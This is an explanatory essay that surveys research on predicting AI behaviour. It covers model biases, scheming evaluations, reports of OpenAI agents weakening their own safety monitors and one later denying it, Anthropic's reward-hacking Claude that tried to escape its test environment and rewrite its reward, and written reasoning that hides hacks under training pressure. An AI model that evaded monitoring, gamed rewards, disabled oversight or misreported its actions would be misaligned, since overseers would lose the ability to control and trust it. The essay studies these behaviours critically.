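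People make smaller leaps of this kind whenever they decide what to use a language model for. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how well people do this (MIT, *Large language models don't behave like people*, 2024). Participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then guessed whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. Participants guessed quite well about people but much worse about language models.

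If Stich was right that we measure others against ourselves, we should expect this. Almost anyone who can invert a matrix can also do simple arithmetic, so people wrongly assume the same of a language model. When wrong answers mattered most, simpler models did better than GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4's good answers led people to trust it with questions it got wrong.

The researchers thought people might get better at judging models with practice. People have since had two more years of practice, and the models have changed a great deal, so we can't infer from the study how well people judge today's models.

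### Human biases or rational choice?

One could predict a language model's choices from what people choose or from what is rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared both with twelve models' answers to questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. One of Kahneman and Tversky's questions has two parts. In the first, a person receives 1,000 and chooses between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, she receives 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory.

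Six questions were about preferences like these, and another ten were about beliefs, where the rational answer follows from the evidence. The table gives results for some of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models.

| | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like answers about preferences, out of 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: correct answers about beliefs, out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

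The larger and newer models had more human-like preferences but more rational beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that the first change came from training on human feedback and the second from more data and computing power. If the pattern is general, a forecaster should expect a large model to judge the odds correctly and then choose much as a person would.

Six questions are very few, however, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Kahneman and Tversky's question has been in print since 1979, so a model may have learned the usual answer from its training data. But a more recent task gave a similar result. When models decided how much to invest in various shares, the larger ones were more influenced by how striking the price chart looked, as people are. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, so a forecaster also needs to know what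 instructions the model was given.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. They reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on memory as easily. All five models did better than people in the Iowa gambling task. A language model has no body, so good play evidently doesn't require the bodily reactions that Damasio emphasised, but this result doesn't show how people play well.

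The two good decks paid equally well in the long run, and by the end people drew from them about equally. Three of the models drew more often from the deck with rarer penalties, and the other two from the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. Rational choice predicts that a player will avoid the bad decks, but not which good deck it will favour.

In another task, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet some of their points on the colour of the box that hid a coin. If a winning bet gains as much as a losing one loses, then with six red boxes and four blue, each point staked on red gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so betting as much as possible gives the highest average score. The same is true with nine red boxes and one blue. People bet only about a quarter of their points when the split was six to four, and much more when the odds were better. OpenAI's o4-mini and the Chinese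 model DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30 per cent and scored worse than people.

All five models nearly always bet on the more common colour, as rational choice predicts, but only two bet close to the amount it recommends. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Rationality Check!* that larger models were more rational overall, and that models resembled people in some tests and differed widely from them in others. A few trials of the particular model on similar choices are therefore likely to be a better guide to what it will choose than a general assumption that it is human-like or rational.

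### Chimpanzees and scheming

Predictions about an AI system's goals matter most when the system might be hiding them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. It gives the example of a stock trader who breaks the law to earn as much as possible and covers his tracks. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for this kind of behaviour, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to reason about rules against scheming before acting, the model's rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

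The trader has a motive, but counting distortions doesn't establish that a model has one. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the training may have made o3 more honest or just better at recognising tests. OpenAI acknowledged that recognising tests could have affected the results.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s a chimpanzee called Washoe learned more than a hundred signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, though she could have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16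 signs repeatedly demanding an orange. He may simply have learned to keep signing until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers on scheming are making similar mistakes, including relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using mental terms too freely. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs, said that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that their developers had a different goal. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have been scheming, or they may have been obeying an unusually forceful instruction. A control condition without the forceful wording would help to distinguish these explanations. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

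### Wrong goals and random errors

When an AI system fails, it may be consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or it may be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by running the same task many times and splitting the error in two:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose an agent should spend £100. If it spends £120 every time, its squared error is 20² = 400, all from bias. If it spends £80 half the time and £120 the other half, its average is correct and its squared error is again 400, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

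Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Longer runs were also more incoherent than shorter runs of the same question, with about the same accuracy, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

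If they are right, an intentional model will often predict AI failures badly, because no single goal fits all the runs. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the system becomes more predictable. Suppose a small model has an error of 400, with 20 per cent from variance, and a larger one has an error of 100, with 60 per cent from variance. The larger model is more incoherent, but its error from variance is 60, compared with 80 for the small model.

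The measure is also an imperfect guide to goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a fact wrong rather than a harmful goal. A burglar who tries a different window each night is pursuing the same goal by different methods. The distinction between bias and variance is still useful for reducing errors, because combining answers from several runs reduces errors from variance but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

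### Over-persistence or evasion

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a harder case, in which two of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, weakened safety monitoring while doing routine coding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later wrongly denied weakening them.

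According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, OpenAI is investigating whether the agents' behaviour was "benign overpersistence" or a propensity to evade monitoring specifically. Both explanations can be put in terms of goals. The agent either wants to finish its task and removes whatever seems to be in the way, or it wants to avoid being watched. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when monitoring gets in the way of the task.

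CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation". Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to look for one by running paired evaluations, restarting agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examining the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation could give an agent two versions of a task, one obstructed by a monitor and the other by something equally inconvenient but unrelated to safety. An over-persistent agent should remove both obstacles about equally often, while one that evades monitoring should remove the monitor more often. Restarting the agent many times would show whether the behaviour was typical or, as Hägele and colleagues might expect, one of many inconsistent results.

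Over-persistence may not be harmless either. After an earlier incident at OpenAI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that getting round restrictions to complete a task is the most classic failure of alignment. He also thought that monitoring would not be enough as such systems got better at escaping. An agent that isn't trying to avoid monitoring could still do a great deal of damage while completing its task.

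### What training rewarded

Another way to predict an AI system's behaviour is the design stance, which starts from how its developers trained it. Anthropic tried this after Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic's first analysis named recklessness and motivated reasoning as likely problems in the model. By motivated reasoning, it meant that Claude interpreted contrary evidence to fit its original assumption. But Anthropic also blamed the tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, and in some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target. A false belief can therefore explain part of Claude's behaviour.

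Anthropic also suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. It deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 of its own training environments that allowed this. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward. The same model without this training didn't do these things to a comparable degree. Because the two models differed in this training, the comparison is better evidence of a cause than the earlier diagnosis of recklessness.

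It is hard to predict how far such habits spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code. The model also began giving dangerous advice in unrelated conversations and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. By contrast, Anthropic's "Hacker Opus", which had learned to cheat on badly designed tasks, cheated when it was working for a grade, but refused to help users with terrorist plots as reliably as the ordinary model did. It complied with such requests only when the prompt said that its work would be graded and it could see the grader.

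Someone who knew only that both models had learned to do something bad could not have predicted both results. Hacker Opus's behaviour fits the explanation "it does whatever earns a good grade" well, but it also fits the idea that a visible grader acts as a cue, like the egg that triggers the goose's pulling motion. An experimenter could test this by convincing the model that the grader was disconnected. A model that wanted a good grade should then stop cheating, while one that carried on would resemble the robot that kept firing at a blue hologram.

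Some researchers are trying to predict such traits without assuming goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. A forecaster can also count how often a model shows a trait. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 per cent of the time, and several other companies' models had rates of 10 per cent or more. Someone choosing between these models can use the rates without knowing what goals, if any, the models have.

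### Emotion concepts inside a model

Language models sometimes write as if they were frustrated or anxious. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and the team found patterns in those numbers that correspond to emotion concepts. According to a reply, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they found 171 patterns, for states such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. The patterns tracked how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation was and influenced what Claude wrote.

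That influence is the more important finding, because a pattern that appeared in sad conversations without influencing anything might only record what the text was about. A reader can recognise that a character is desperate without being desperate herself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so they may develop machinery that imitates human psychology.

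Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" for their effects. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and their measurements can't show whether it does, because a pattern could influence Claude's writing in the same way with or without any accompanying feeling.

The reply also questions how closely the states resemble human emotions. The same emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity in people, whereas Claude's patterns were distinct and consistent. An emotion also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation in people and animals. Claude's patterns changed its output without any such reorganisation, so someone who expected a "desperate" model to behave like a desperate person could be badly wrong.

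A forecaster can test whether the pattern for desperation predicts what Claude does next without relying on the comparison with people. This should be easier than recognising anger in brain scans like those of Sanfey's team. As Stanford University's Luo Lab points out, researchers can inspect every component of a language model, although they don't yet understand how the components work together. The lab considers it debatable whether we can learn anything from the results about emotion in biological brains.

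### A model's written reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning shows what led to the answer, using an experiment much like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note of what someone else had chosen. The hint often changed the answer, but Summerfield and colleagues report that the written reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some researchers interpreted this as a sign of deception, but a model may leave out the hint without intending to deceive, just as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

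Training can make written reasons less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, unconnected with any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

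Suppose there were 100 hacks at first and, matching the 26 per cent rise in signs of hacking, 126 later. The hacks that the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would think the problem was shrinking. Counting words related to hacking would be even more misleading. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, and it encourages other companies to keep reasoning readable.

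Models may also differ in how easily they can change their written reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities in which researchers asked 13 models to alter their reasoning while solving a problem, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, so they would have had trouble hiding their reasoning on request. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't among the 13, has more control over its reasoning than any other current model.

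An accurate reason may still not be reassuring. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon rejected a way of cheating because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. If that was the real reason, the model might behave differently when it thought no researcher would find out.
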